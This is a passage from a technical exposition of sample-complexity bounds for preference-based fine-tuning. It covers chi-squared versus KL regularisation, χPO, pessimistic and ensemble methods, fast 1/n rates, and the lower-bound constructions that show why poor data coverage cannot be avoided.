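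DPO has a guarantee of this kind. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, state that its regularised gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

√( C_max · R² e^(4R) log(N/δ) / n ),

where R is the reward range. The penalty does not help in this argument. The regularised gap counts the penalty in both the true and the fitted score of each policy, so it drops out when the proof compares the two scores, and the same two reward errors remain.

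### Splitting the gap

Now let the learner maximise the fitted reward minus a chi-squared penalty,

Ĵ(π) = E_π[r̂] − β · (C^π − 1)/2,

where (C^π − 1)/2 is the chi-squared divergence of π from the reference policy. Since the learned policy has the highest penalised score, Ĵ(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π̂), and therefore

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The first bracket is the amount by which the penalised score underrates the comparator. The second is the amount by which it overrates the learned policy. Comparisons do not determine the level of r̂, so the proof measures every reward relative to the reference policy's average, which leaves the sum unchanged. The change of measure then gives

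underrating of the comparator ≤ √C* · ε + β(C* − 1)/2,

overrating of the learned policy ≤ √Ĉ · ε − β(Ĉ − 1)/2.

The penalty has a plus sign in the first line, where it lowers the comparator's estimated value and so adds to the bound, and a minus sign in the second, where it offsets overestimation of the learned policy's value.

### Cancelling the learned policy's coverage

The reward error of the learned policy grows like √Ĉ, while its penalty grows like Ĉ. For large Ĉ the penalty is larger, so their difference has a maximum. Completing the square shows what it is:

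√Ĉ · ε − βĈ/2 = ε²/(2β) − (β/2)(√Ĉ − ε/β)² ≤ ε²/(2β).

This is the inequality √(Dε²) − βD ≤ ε²/(4β) with D = Ĉ and β/2 in place of β. The right-hand side does not contain Ĉ, so the learned policy's coverage no longer matters, however badly the rest of the policy class is covered. Adding the two lines gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √C* · ε + βC*/2 + ε²/(2β).

The first term is statistical error, the possible error in the comparator's estimated reward, and it does not depend on β. The second is the loss from regularisation, which is present even with a perfect reward because the penalty discourages the learner from moving to the comparator. It grows in proportion to β. The third is over-optimisation, the loss from moving towards responses whose fitted reward is too high. It shrinks as β grows, because a stronger penalty limits this movement.

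The table shows the three terms for ε = 0.05 and C* = 2, with rewards between 0 and 1.

| β | Statistical | Regularisation | Over-optimisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.001 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.07 |

The bounds in the first and last rows exceed the reward range, so they are vacuous. Against a comparator with C* = 20, the regularisation term is ten times larger in every row, the statistical term is about three times larger, and the over-optimisation term is unchanged. If β is of order 1/√n, all three terms shrink like 1/√n, and the best constant factor in β depends on C*.

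The comparator can also be the reference policy, for which C* = 1. The bound then limits how much worse training can make the model.

### Why a KL penalty does not cancel the error

The cancellation works because the chi-squared divergence and the transfer of reward error depend on the same quantity, the mean square of the probability ratio. The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio, and Song and colleagues calculate that it allows a ratio of up to exp(KL/π(a|x)) on a response. If the KL divergence is 0.5 and the policy gives a response 10% of the time, the ratio for that response can be as large as about 148.

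The closed-form solution of the KL-regularised objective shows what happens if KL takes the place of chi-squared in the last step. Let g(x,a) be the amount by which the fitted reward overrates a response. The largest value of E_π[g] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) over all policies is the average over prompts of

β log E_ref[ exp(g(x,a)/β) ],

by the same calculation that produced β log Z(x), with g in place of the reward. A small mean squared error is not enough to keep this small. The exponential gives a large error on a few rare responses far more weight than the mean square does.

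Suppose the fitted reward is 1 too high on a group of responses that make up one in 10,000 of the reference policy's answers, and correct elsewhere. With β = 0.05, the fitted reward overestimates some policy by 0.54 more than that policy's KL penalty, which is more than half the reward range. With a chi-squared penalty of the same strength, this excess is at most about 0.001. Keeping the excess small with a KL penalty requires β above roughly 1/log(10,000), or 0.11.

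A dataset of n comparisons provides little information about responses that have probability below about 1/n under the reference policy. For the KL penalty to guard against errors on these responses, β must be at least of order R/log n. Going from a million comparisons to a trillion only halves that value, so the loss from regularisation falls very slowly. With the chi-squared penalty, β can be of order 1/√n. Huang and colleagues build on this comparison by constructing a problem that proves DPO can fail at every β.

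A proof can still use a KL penalty if the pessimism comes from somewhere else. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), the learner maximises its score under an unfavourable reward, and the likelihood loss makes it costly to choose a reward that fits the data badly. The proof uses the same inequality, at − bt² ≤ a²/(4b), but t is now the size of the reward error instead of the root of a coverage coefficient, and the squared term comes from the likelihood. The KL penalty on the learned policy cancels nothing, and the proof simply drops it because it can't be negative. With β = 1/√n, the resulting reward gap is at most of order

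[ e^(2R)(C_r² + 1)√(log(N/δ)) + KL(π*‖π_ref) ] / √n,

where N now measures the size of the reward class and C_r is a coverage coefficient for the comparator that depends on that class, like the one Zhan and colleagues use. The difficulty is computing the policy, since the simple loss that implements this idea for language models has the guarantee only under a convexity condition that neural networks do not satisfy.

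Some empirical evidence also favours chi-squared. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared penalties in five environments where a policy can exploit flaws in the reward, including one where it controls glucose levels. Chi-squared penalties often led to a higher true reward than KL penalties when each was set to its best strength.

### From the penalty to a one-line change in DPO

A developer could apply the argument directly by fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning with a chi-squared penalty. Huang and colleagues instead derive a loss that fits the policy to the comparisons in one step, as DPO does.

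Take a penalty given by any f-divergence with a differentiable f. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the penalised score. So the reward minus the marginal penalty must be the same for every response to a prompt:

r(x,a) − β f′( π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) ) = Z(x).

For KL, f′(z) = log z + 1, which leads back to DPO. For chi-squared, f′(z) = z − 1. Adding the two penalties gives the link function

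φ(z) = z + log z.

The term Z(x) again cancels from the difference between two responses. The χPO loss is therefore the DPO loss with φ in place of the logarithm:

−Σ log σ( β φ(π(a₊|x)/π_ref(a₊|x)) − β φ(π(a₋|x)/π_ref(a₋|x)) ).

The algorithm also clips the difference inside σ to the interval from −2R to 2R.

The penalty includes a KL part because the chi-squared penalty alone can push the best policy's probability for a response to zero, where the equation above no longer holds. Take two responses that the reference policy gives equally often, with β = 0.25. Under a pure chi-squared penalty, once the better response has a reward advantage of 0.5, the best policy always gives that response. Advantages of 0.5 and 1 therefore lead to the same policy, so the reward can't be recovered from it. With the KL part added, the better response gets probability 0.74 when its advantage is 0.5 and 0.91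 when it is 1. Every probability stays positive because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as z approaches zero.

The guarantee comes from the chi-squared part of the penalty, and the weight on the KL part hardly affects it. Huang and colleagues prove the same bound, up to a small constant factor, for φ(z) = z + γ log z with any 0 < γ ≤ 1.

The splitting step assumed that the learned policy π̂ maximises its fitted reward minus the penalty. χPO never runs this optimisation, but its policy still satisfies the assumption. If we define the policy's implicit reward as r̂(x,a) = βφ(π̂(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)), the condition on the marginal penalty holds automatically, with Z(x) = 0. Since the penalised score is concave in the policy, π̂ maximises its implicit reward minus the penalty over all policies. DPO policies have the same property with the KL penalty, so the two methods differ only in how much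 reward error the penalty can cancel.

### How far the policy can move

The two penalties put very different limits on the probability ratios of the best regularised policy. Suppose the true rewards lie between 0 and R. Averaging the equation r = βφ(π/π_ref) + Z over the reference policy's responses shows that Z is at least −β. Hence φ(π/π_ref) is at most 1 + R/β. As φ(z) ≥ z whenever z ≥ 1, the ratio itself obeys

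π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) ≤ 1 + R/β.

Under KL, the ratio can be as large as about exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is about 485 million under KL and 21 under the mixed penalty. A response that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 times can therefore get nearly all the probability under KL, but at most 0.21% under the mixed penalty, even if its reward is the highest possible.

The same limit explains the regularisation term βC*. If a response that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 times really is the best, the mixed penalty prevents the learner from using it often, however clear the evidence. For a comparator that always gives that response, C* is 10,000 and the βC* term in the bound is 500.

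The mixed penalty is also stronger than KL at the same β in ordinary cases. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, β = 0.5 and 6 wins in 10, DPO gives the winning response a probability of 0.69, while χPO gives it 0.60. A β that works well for DPO may therefore not suit χPO.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Huang and colleagues' main theorem applies the argument to χPO with every constant included. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all comparators at once,

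J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 32√2 · V e^(2R) √( C* log(N/δ)/n ) + βC* + 256 · V² e^(4R) log(N/δ)/(βn).

Here N is the number of policies in the class, and V, which is at least R, bounds the differences in implicit reward. The three terms are again statistical error, regularisation and over-optimisation. The exponentials come from the bound on ε².

The constants are too large for planning the size of a dataset. With R = 1, V = 2, C* = 2, a million policies and δ = 0.05, the first term alone stays above 0.1 until there are about 1.5 billion comparisons. The theorem shows which quantities matter and how the gap scales with them.

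One constant needs a small correction. The proof bounds the comparator's KL divergence by its chi-squared divergence, but this can fail because the chi-squared divergence is defined with a factor of 1/2. For example, if two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, a policy that always gives one of them has a KL divergence of 0.69 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.5. Huang and colleagues note elsewhere in the same work that KL is never more than twice the chi-squared divergence, and using that inequality changes βC* to 1.5βC*.

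The theorem makes three assumptions besides Bradley–Terry preferences. The first, realisability, is that the policy class contains the best policy under the mixed penalty at the learner's β. That policy depends on β, so a class can satisfy the assumption at one value of β and violate it at another.

The second assumption is that implicit rewards are bounded. For every policy in the class, the value of βφ(π/π_ref) may differ by at most V between any two responses. A class built from reward functions between 0 and R, one of which is the true reward, satisfies both assumptions with V ≤ 2R. For a neural network that represents the policy directly, V may be much larger, and removing the policies that exceed a chosen bound would require checking every pair of responses.

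The clipping in the loss keeps V out of the statistical error ε², but the penalised score uses the unclipped implicit reward, so the proof has to account for the effect of clipping. Clipping changes a reward difference only if the fitted value exceeds 2R in absolute value. The true difference is at most R, so the error is then at least R, and by Markov's inequality this happens on at most a fraction ε²/R² of the reference policy's pairs. On those pairs, the additional error is at most V. When the same change of measure transfers the bound to another policy, V enters the theorem through a factor of at most 1 + V/R on the transferred error.

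A bound on implicit rewards also limits every policy's ratios to roughly V/β, but this limit grows as β shrinks, so the coverage problem remains. Putting C_max ≈ V/β into the crude bound, without using the cancellation, gives an error of about √(V/β) · ε plus the regularisation term βC*. Even the best β leaves a gap of order n^(−1/3), which the cancellation improves to n^(−1/2).

The third assumption is that both responses in every comparison come from the reference policy. If they came from another model μ, the bound on the reward error under a policy π would include the factor √E_π[π/μ], while the penalty would still depend on π/π_ref. A response that π_ref gives often and μ almost never gives would then carry little penalty despite its uncertain reward. Defining the penalty relative to μ would restore the cancellation, provided the learner can compute μ's probabilities. Viano and colleagues'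 bounds with single-policy coverage also require the data to come from the reference policy.

Huang and colleagues also analyse the two-stage version, which fits a reward model with values between 0 and R and then optimises against it. Its bound has R in place of V. The learner estimates the penalty from a finite set of prompts, and a few huge ratios would make that estimate unreliable, so the penalty uses the capped ratio π/(π_ref + ηπ), which never exceeds 1/η. The bound also gains a term of order R√(log N/m), where N is the number of policies and m is the number of prompts in the optimisation stage, plus any error from the reinforcement learning algorithm. These prompts need no human labels, so m is easy to increase.

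### Ratios over long responses

For language models, the ratio in φ is for a whole response, so it is a product over tokens. If a policy makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely than the reference policy does, the ratio for the response is about 13,800, while its logarithm, which DPO uses, is only 9.5. With β = 0.05, the extra term in χPO is about 690, which the algorithm clips to 2R unless the other response in the pair has a similarly large ratio. A clipped pair contributes no gradient during training.

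The limit on ratios is also much tighter per token in long responses. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the best policy under the mixed penalty can make a 100-token response at most 21 times as likely as under the starting model, an average increase of about 3% per token. The corresponding KL limit allows about 22% per token. A theorem that compares the learned policy only with well-covered comparators therefore compares it with policies that stay quite close to the starting model over whole responses.

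Training can be unstable in practice for related reasons. Huang and colleagues report that the ratios sometimes caused instability, and their experiments use a modified link function. In it, a power such as z^(1/4) can replace z, and the exponent is capped. They say, without writing out the proof, that the resulting weaker divergences also have guarantees with single-policy coverage, at slower rates. Viano and colleagues found that adding a chi-squared penalty to their method could make it numerically unstable.

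### Other sources of reward error

The steps after the bound on ε² do not depend on how the learner obtained its reward, so a different kind of feedback or noise changes ε but not the rest of the argument.

Viano and colleagues use this to remove the exponential dependence on the reward range. In their setting, each comparison comes with a rating gap, a number that says how much better the preferred response is. If these numbers equal the true reward differences plus Gaussian noise of variance v, fitting ratings and choices together gives a regularised gap of order

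√( C_max · min{e^R R², R² + v} · log(N/δ)/n ),

up to logarithmic factors. For R = 3 and v = 1, the minimum is 10 instead of 181. Adding a chi-squared penalty replaces C_max by the comparator's coefficient, by the same cancellation. The improvement relies on ratings that agree with the reward behind people's choices, and very noisy ratings bring the exponential factor back.

Unreliable labels work in the opposite direction. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SquareχPO*, keep the χPO link function but replace the logistic loss with the squared difference between the predicted preference probability and the label. This loss never exceeds 1, whereas the logistic loss has no upper limit in general, so a few false labels can do less damage. They suppose that each label comes from an arbitrary bad source with probability α. To protect privacy, the data collector then keeps each label with probability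 q > 1/2 and flips it otherwise. With a suitable β, the reward gap is at most of order

e^(2R) · (V/R) · √C* · ( c√(log(N/δ)/n) + √α ), where c = 1/(2q − 1).

The extra error from privacy shrinks to zero as n grows. If the collector randomly flips 27% of the labels, c is about 2.2, so the same accuracy takes a little under five times as many comparisons. Corruption leaves a term that does not shrink with n. With 1% bad labels, √α is 0.1, and for R = 1, V = 2 and C* = 2, multiplying by the factor in front gives about 2, twice the reward range. If the corruption happens after the random flipping, the corruption term grows further, from √α to √(αc). Zhou and colleagues believe that a sharper analysis could replace √α by α, which would make the guarantee informative for small amounts of corruption.

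## Faster rates when the penalty counts in the score

The bounds on the reward gap shrink like 1/√n at best, so a gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many comparisons. The regularised gap can shrink like 1/n, in which case ten times as many are enough.

The rates are faster because the penalised objective is nearly flat around its maximum. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the best response, and moving a little probability elsewhere lowers the reward in proportion to the amount moved. With a KL penalty, the best policy π_β is random, and a small shift of probability away from it changes the reward and the penalty by almost equal amounts, so the penalised score hardly changes.

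### A loss that is quadratic in the reward error

Suppose the learner fits a reward r̂ and uses the closed-form solution π̂(a|x) ∝ π_ref(a|x) exp(r̂(x,a)/β). By the identity derived earlier, its regularised gap equals β · KL(π̂‖π_β). To see how this depends on the reward error g = r̂ − r, connect the two policies by a path. For t between 0 and 1, let

π_t(a|x) ∝ π_ref(a|x) exp( (r(x,a) + t·g(x,a))/β ),

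so that π_0 is π_β and π_1 is π̂. Fix a prompt and let Λ(t) be the logarithm of the sum that normalises π_t. Differentiating it gives the mean and the variance of the error over responses from π_t:

Λ′(t) = E_(π_t)[g]/β, Λ″(t) = Var_(π_t)(g)/β².

The log ratio of π̂ to π_β at a response is g/β − (Λ(1) − Λ(0)). Its average over π̂ is the KL divergence, which is therefore Λ′(1) − (Λ(1) − Λ(0)). Integration by parts turns this into the integral of tΛ″(t), and so

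regularised gap = (1/β) ∫₀¹ t · Var_(π_t)(g) dt ≤ (1/(2β)) · max_t Var_(π_t)(g).

The loss is quadratic in the error, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. The variance also doesn't depend on the constant for each prompt that comparisons can't determine. Zhao and colleagues give a looser version, with the mean square of g in place of its variance and without the factor 1/2.

In the two-response example, the true reward difference is 1, the reference policy is uniform and β = 0.5. The table shows what happens when the learner misjudges this difference. All changes are relative to π_β.

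| Fitted difference | Probability of better response | Change in reward | Change in penalty | Regularised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.832 | −0.0488 | −0.0437 | 0.0051 |
| 0.9 | 0.858 | −0.0226 | −0.0215 | 0.0012 |
| 1.1 | 0.900 | +0.0195 | +0.0204 | 0.0009 |
| 1.2 | 0.917 | +0.0360 | +0.0394 | 0.0034 |

An error of 0.2 lowers the score by at most about 0.005, and an error of 0.1 lowers it by about 0.001. The variance bound for the first row is 0.0056, so it is nearly tight here. The change in reward alone is roughly proportional to the error, and the total is this small only because a matching change in the penalty offsets most of it.

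This also limits how much a fast rate helps when only reward matters. The reward gap against a comparator π* is at most the regularised gap plus β · KL(π*‖π_ref). If the regularised gap is at most A/(βn) and the KL divergence is K, the total A/(βn) + βK is smallest at β = √(A/(Kn)), where it equals 2√(AK/n). So even if A does not depend on β, this bound on the reward gap shrinks only as 1/√n.

### From the path to the data

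The likelihood argument bounds the reward error on responses from the reference policy, but the formula above uses the error on responses from the policies π_t, which depend on the unknown reward. The published bounds differ mainly in how they handle this mismatch.

Xiong and colleagues avoid the path and use the standard proof for pessimistic methods. Suppose r̂ is an underestimate, meaning r̂ ≤ r for every response. Replacing r by r̂ in the learned policy's score can then only lower that score. Since π̂ is the best policy for r̂, replacing it by π_β lowers the score further. The penalty of π_β now appears on both sides and drops out, which leaves

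J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂) ≤ E_(π_β)[r − r̂].

This bound needs only single-policy coverage, but it is linear in the error. In the first row of the table, if the learner underrates the better response by 0.2 and rates the other correctly, the bound is 0.18 and the true gap is 0.005. For linear rewards with d features, the method needs on the order of d/ε² comparisons to reach a gap of ε. Zhao and colleagues show that this proof can't give a better rate. Its uncertainty term depends on a matrix of summed feature products, which grows at most in proportion to n, so the term can't fall faster than 1/√n.

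*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) introduced the quadratic expansion and obtained the 1/n rate. Its learner uses the fitted reward as it is, without any pessimism. The policies π_t might then favour any response, so the proof has to bound the error everywhere. It does so with the coverage coefficient based on disagreement between candidate rewards, written D²(x,a) for a single response. As Zhao and colleagues adapt the result to a fixed dataset, the required number of samples is of order

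D²_max · log N / (βε),

where N is the number of candidate rewards and D²_max is the largest coefficient of any response. This is all-policy coverage.

For example, take the earlier reference policy, which gives response A 50% of the time, B 49.9% and C 0.1%. Suppose any combination of rewards for the three responses is possible, so that learning one response's reward reveals nothing about the others. For directly observed rewards, D² is then one over the response's probability under the reference policy, and D²_max is 1,000 because of C. Now let the true rewards be 1, 0 and 0, with β = 0.5. The best regularised policy gives C about once in 4,000 responses, and the average of D² over its responses is 2.2. With a bound that used this average instead of D²_max, about 450 times fewer samples would be enough for the same guarantee.

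### Why an underestimate helps

Zhao and colleagues prove such a bound by adding pessimism to the quadratic expansion. Their algorithm fits a reward by least squares, subtracts an uncertainty penalty proportional to D(x,a)/√n, and then substitutes the result, r̂, into the closed-form solution. With high probability, r̂ underestimates the true reward everywhere, so g ≤ 0.

Let M(t) be the mean square of g over responses from π_t. Its derivative for a given prompt is

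M′(t) = (1/β) · ( E_(π_t)[g³] − E_(π_t)[g²] · E_(π_t)[g] ).

When g is never positive, this derivative is never positive either. Write Y = −g, which is at least zero. By Jensen's inequality, E[Y³] ≥ E[Y²]^(3/2) ≥ E[Y²] · E[Y], and changing the signs back gives M′(t) ≤ 0. So M is largest at t = 0, where the policy is π_β, and the regularised gap is at most

(1/(2β)) · E_(π_β)[(r̂ − r)²].

As t increases, the policy takes probability away from the responses whose reward the learner underrates most. These responses have the largest squared errors, so the average squared error falls along the path. Overestimates have the opposite effect, because the policy shifts probability towards the responses whose reward the learner overrates most.

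A small example shows how much the sign of an error can matter. Suppose β = 0.05 and every response has a true reward of 0.5, so the best regularised policy is the reference policy. The fitted reward is off by 0.5 on a group of responses that the reference policy gives one time in 10,000. If the fitted reward is too high, the learned policy gives those responses 69% of the time, and its regularised gap is 0.29. If it is too low, the gap is about 0.000005. The bound above is 0.00025, which holds for the underestimate but is far too small for the overestimate.

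The number of samples is now of order D²* · log N/(βε), where D²* is the average of D² over responses from π_β. For N candidates and directly observed rewards, the constants in the proof give a gap of at most about

171 · D²* · log(2N/δ) / (βn).

In the example with responses A, B and C, suppose each candidate gives each response one of 100 possible reward values, which makes a million candidates. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 13,000/n. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 then takes 1.3 million samples, and a gap of 0.001 takes 13 million. These numbers are large for such a simple problem, but making the gap ten times smaller takes only ten times as much data. Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound that includes a coverage factor, so some dependence on coverage is unavoidable under a KL penalty.

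### The same argument with comparisons

Most of this also applies to preference data. Zhao and colleagues fit the reward by maximum likelihood, subtract a similar penalty and use the same closed form. The fitted reward may be off by an unknown constant b(x) for each prompt, so r̂ may not be an underestimate. But r̂ − b is an underestimate with high probability, and subtracting b(x) from all rewards for a prompt doesn't change the policy. The proof therefore uses r̂ − b in place of r̂, and the required number of comparisons is again of order D²* · log N/(βε).

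The coefficient D² has to allow for the same constant, but the printed definition lets the constant differ between responses, which would make every coefficient zero. The proof works if the constant b(x) is the difference between the two candidate rewards, averaged over the reference policy's responses. The theorem is also stated with the largest probability ratio of π_β in place of D²*, but the printed proof only establishes the version with D²*.

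Running the method would require working out the size of the penalty. The printed formula reuses the constants for directly observed rewards, while the lemma for comparisons leaves its constant unspecified. That constant must account for the flatness of the logistic curve, which alone contributes a factor κ² of about 26 for rewards between 0 and 1. Computing D²(x,a) for a neural network is harder still, since it requires a search over pairs of candidate rewards for every response. Zhao and colleagues point to heuristic approximations.

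### Doing without pessimism

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* drops the penalty for uncertainty and still obtains a 1/n rate without assuming that the data cover every policy. Its offline algorithm is ordinary RLHF with exact optimisation.

The proof relies on the limit that a KL penalty puts on probability ratios, which holds in both directions. If a candidate reward lies between 0 and 1, the factor exp(reward/β) lies between 1 and e^(1/β), and so does its average over the reference policy. Dividing one by the other gives

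e^(−1/β) ≤ π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) ≤ e^(1/β)

for the best regularised policy of every candidate reward. The policies π_t on the path obey the same limits, because their rewards are mixtures of r and r̂. Nobody has to assume that the data cover them, since the KL penalty already bounds their coverage coefficients.

When the reference policy generated the comparisons, this leads to a short bound. The variance of g under π_t is at most its mean squared distance from any constant, including the average of g under the reference policy. Changing the measure from π_t to π_ref then costs a single factor e^(1/β). With ε² for the mean squared error of the fitted reward differences, as before, the variance under the reference policy is ε²/2, and so

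regularised gap ≤ e^(1/β) · ε² / (4β).

The published theorem has a larger factor, because its proof changes the measure for both responses in a pair. It requires

n ≥ (6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · C · log(N/δ) / (target gap),

where C measures how well the data cover the reference policy, and equals 1 if that policy generated them. The table compares the two for a target gap of 0.01, a million candidates and δ = 0.05. For the short bound, it uses the earlier result that ε² is at most 2κ² log(N/δ)/n.

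| β | e^(1/β) | Comparisons by the short bound | e^(2/β + 1) | Comparisons by the published theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 59,000 | 20 | 200,000 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 320,000 | 148 | 3 million |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 4.8 billion | 1.3 billion | 130 trillion |

At β = 1, leaving out pessimism weakens the guarantee only modestly, and the algorithm is much simpler. At β = 0.1, neither bound is useful in practice. The rate is still 1/n, but it is informative only when n is well above e^(1/β), or equivalently when β is well above 1/log n. A KL penalty begins to protect against errors on rare responses at the same threshold. The overestimate in the example above gives a gap of 0.29 at β = 0.05, so the problem is not just a loose proof. *Greedy Sampling* leaves the question of whether the exponential factor is necessary to future work.

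The same work extends the argument to preferences that no reward function can describe. The learner looks for a policy that does well against any opponent, with a KL penalty on both players. The gap is how far the policy falls short of the equilibrium value when it faces its strongest opponent. The earlier bound for this problem required data of order 1/ε² for a gap of ε, and the new one requires order 1/ε. The proof must also control the error in the opponent's best reply, which raises the exponential factor to e^(8/β), already about 3,000 at β = 1.

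### Pessimism from an ensemble

Many of the pessimistic methods require knowledge of the policy that generated the responses, which public datasets often don't provide. In UltraFeedback, for example, the responses come from a pool of language models that includes GPT-4, and developers who train a smaller model on them can't look up the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) propose pessimistic ensemble based preference optimisation (PEPO), which gets its pessimism from disagreement between models. PEPO splits the comparisons into L equal parts and trains one policy π̃_ℓ on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. It then scores a response by the lowest implicit reward that any of the L policies gives it.

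Implicit rewards are only determined up to a constant for each prompt, so taking the lowest one makes sense only after putting them on a common level. PEPO subtracts from each log ratio its average ζ_ℓ(x) over responses to the same prompt in the other parts of the data. The best regularised policy for the resulting score is

π̂(a|x) ∝ min_ℓ [ π̃_ℓ(a|x) exp(−ζ_ℓ(x)) ].

Suppose two policies give three responses the probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, and their averages ζ are equal. The lower of the two probabilities for each response is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, so PEPO gives the second response 0.3/0.5 = 60% of the time. Averaging the two policies would make that response the least likely.

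A language model has too many possible responses to normalise these minima directly. One solution is rejection sampling, which draws a response from one of the policies and keeps it with a probability that depends on how far the minimum is below that policy's probability for the response. This takes two draws on average in the example, and more when the policies disagree more. A faster variant applies the minimum to each token in turn, which makes the score even more pessimistic.

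The guarantee rests on a lemma that combines the linear and the quadratic argument. Let E be the mean squared error of PEPO's estimated reward advantages over the responses in the data, and suppose these estimates are never too high. Then the regularised gap is at most

min{ √(C* · E), C_∞ · E/β },

where C* is the averaged coverage coefficient of the comparator and C_∞ is its largest probability ratio, both relative to the policy that generated the data. The square root comes from the linear bound and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The other expression comes from the quadratic bound for underestimates. As E shrinks like 1/n, these become a slow and a fast rate. With both coefficients equal to 2 and β = 0.05, an E of 0.01 gives 0.14 for the slow bound and 0.4 for the fast one. For an E of 0.0001 they are 0.014 and 0.004, so the fast bound is now the smaller. The learner doesn't need to know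 the coefficients, or which of the two bounds applies.

Barla and colleagues state both halves for any comparator, but they prove the fast half only for the best regularised policy. That half also holds for other comparators if C_∞ remains the coefficient of the best regularised policy, since no other policy has a higher penalised score.

Their main theorem adds a bound on E for problems with finitely many prompts and responses. The bound is of order e^R · |X| · |A|²/n up to logarithmic factors, where |X| and |A| are the numbers of prompts and responses. The exponent should probably be 2R, because the proof squares an error that contains the factor e^R but still writes the factor as e^R afterwards. The factor |A|² makes the bound uninformative for whole responses from a language model. The theorem also requires an ensemble of about 3.5 · log(|X||A|²/δ) policies. With 1,000 prompts, 10 responses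 each and δ = 0.05, this comes to 51 policies, whereas the language-model experiments use two to four.

The claim that PEPO's estimates are never too high has a more serious problem. The modified loss is meant to make each policy count k wins in m comparisons as k wins in m + 2, so that with enough policies at least one policy's estimate is probably below the true value. The proof uses this adjusted count for both orders of every pair. If a beats b in 6 of 10 comparisons, the implicit reward advantage of a over b would have to be the log odds of 6/12, which is 0, and the advantage of b over a would have to be the log odds of 4/12, which is −0.69. But for any policy these two advantages are negatives of each other, so no policy can have both values. The lemma is unaffected, because it assumes the underestimate. The theorem needs another argument for why the minimum over the ensemble is low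 enough.

### Other penalties and settings

The dependence on coverage comes from the curvature of the KL penalty. For an f-divergence penalty with coefficient β, the same expansion bounds the regularised gap by 1/(2β) times a weighted sum of squared reward errors. The weight on each response is π_ref/f″(z), where z = π/π_ref and π is a policy on the path.

| Penalty | Curvature f″(z) | Weight on the squared error |
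|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 1 | π_ref |
| KL | 1/z | π |
| Forward KL, which is KL(π_ref‖π) | 1/z² | π²/π_ref |

With the chi-squared penalty, the weights are the reference policy's own probabilities, so only the error on the data matters. Zhao and colleagues prove this for every strongly convex f, meaning f″ ≥ α for some α > 0. The required number of samples is of order log N/(αβε), with no coverage coefficient and no need for pessimism, and the result also holds for comparisons. The curvature of forward KL, by contrast, falls off faster than that of ordinary KL, so errors on responses that a policy gives much more often than the reference policy count for even more.

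The result for strongly convex penalties is weaker than it appears, because these penalties also move the learner's target closer to the reference policy, which makes it easier to reach. In the earlier example with a rare group of overrated responses, the gap is at most 0.00025 under a chi-squared penalty, while it is 0.29 under KL. But if the rare responses really were better, the regularised gap under chi-squared would not include the loss from failing to use them.

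The mixed penalty behind χPO has curvature 1 + 1/z, so it is strongly convex too. Barla and colleagues consider it unclear whether χPO has a fast rate. But for the two-stage version with a bounded reward model and exact optimisation, the expansion gives a 1/n bound if the gap includes the mixed penalty instead of KL.

Fast rates also hold when the learner collects new comparisons during training. *Greedy Sampling* draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy in each round, and the sum of the regularised gaps over T rounds grows like log T, again with a factor e^(1/β). *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a log T bound for multi-step problems, using optimistic reward estimates to guide exploration. Zhao and colleagues note that such results don't transfer directly to a fixed dataset, where the learner can't collect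 the responses it is missing. For PEPO's token-by-token variant, Barla and colleagues prove only the slow-rate half of the lemma.

For private data, the expansion can be combined with the error bounds of Zhou and colleagues, whose method uses the χPO link function. Randomly flipping labels multiplies the number of comparisons needed for a given gap by the same factor as at the slow rate. Corrupting a share α of the labels, however, adds a lasting error of order √α to the slow bound but α/β to the fast, quadratic bound. If we leave out the other constants, corrupting 1% of the labels adds 0.1 to the slow bound, while it adds 0.02 to the fast bound at β = 0.5 and 0.2 at β = 0.05.

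## Lower bounds and constructed failures

A minimax lower bound limits how much a tighter proof or a better method could improve an upper bound. It applies to a family of problems, for example all those with S prompts, A responses and a coverage coefficient of at most C, and shows that every method has at least a certain expected gap on some problem in the family. When the lower bound matches an upper bound, no method can improve the rate without new assumptions or different data. The hard problem may depend on the method and on n, so typical problems can be much easier.

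A constructed failure is a narrower result, a single problem on which one method does badly. If another method does well with the same data, the failure is due to the method, not the data.

### Why poor coverage is unavoidable

Lower-bound proofs usually rely on problems that produce nearly the same data but require different policies. Zhao and colleagues build such a pair from one prompt with two responses. The reference policy gives the first response one time in C. That response's reward is 1/2 + δ in one problem and 1/2 − δ in the other. The second response has reward 1/2 − β log(C − 1) in both. The β log(C − 1) term exactly compensates for the rarity of the first response, so the best regularised policy gives that response with probability σ(δ/β) in the first problem and σ(−δ/β) in the second. Both probabilities are close to a half when δ is small.

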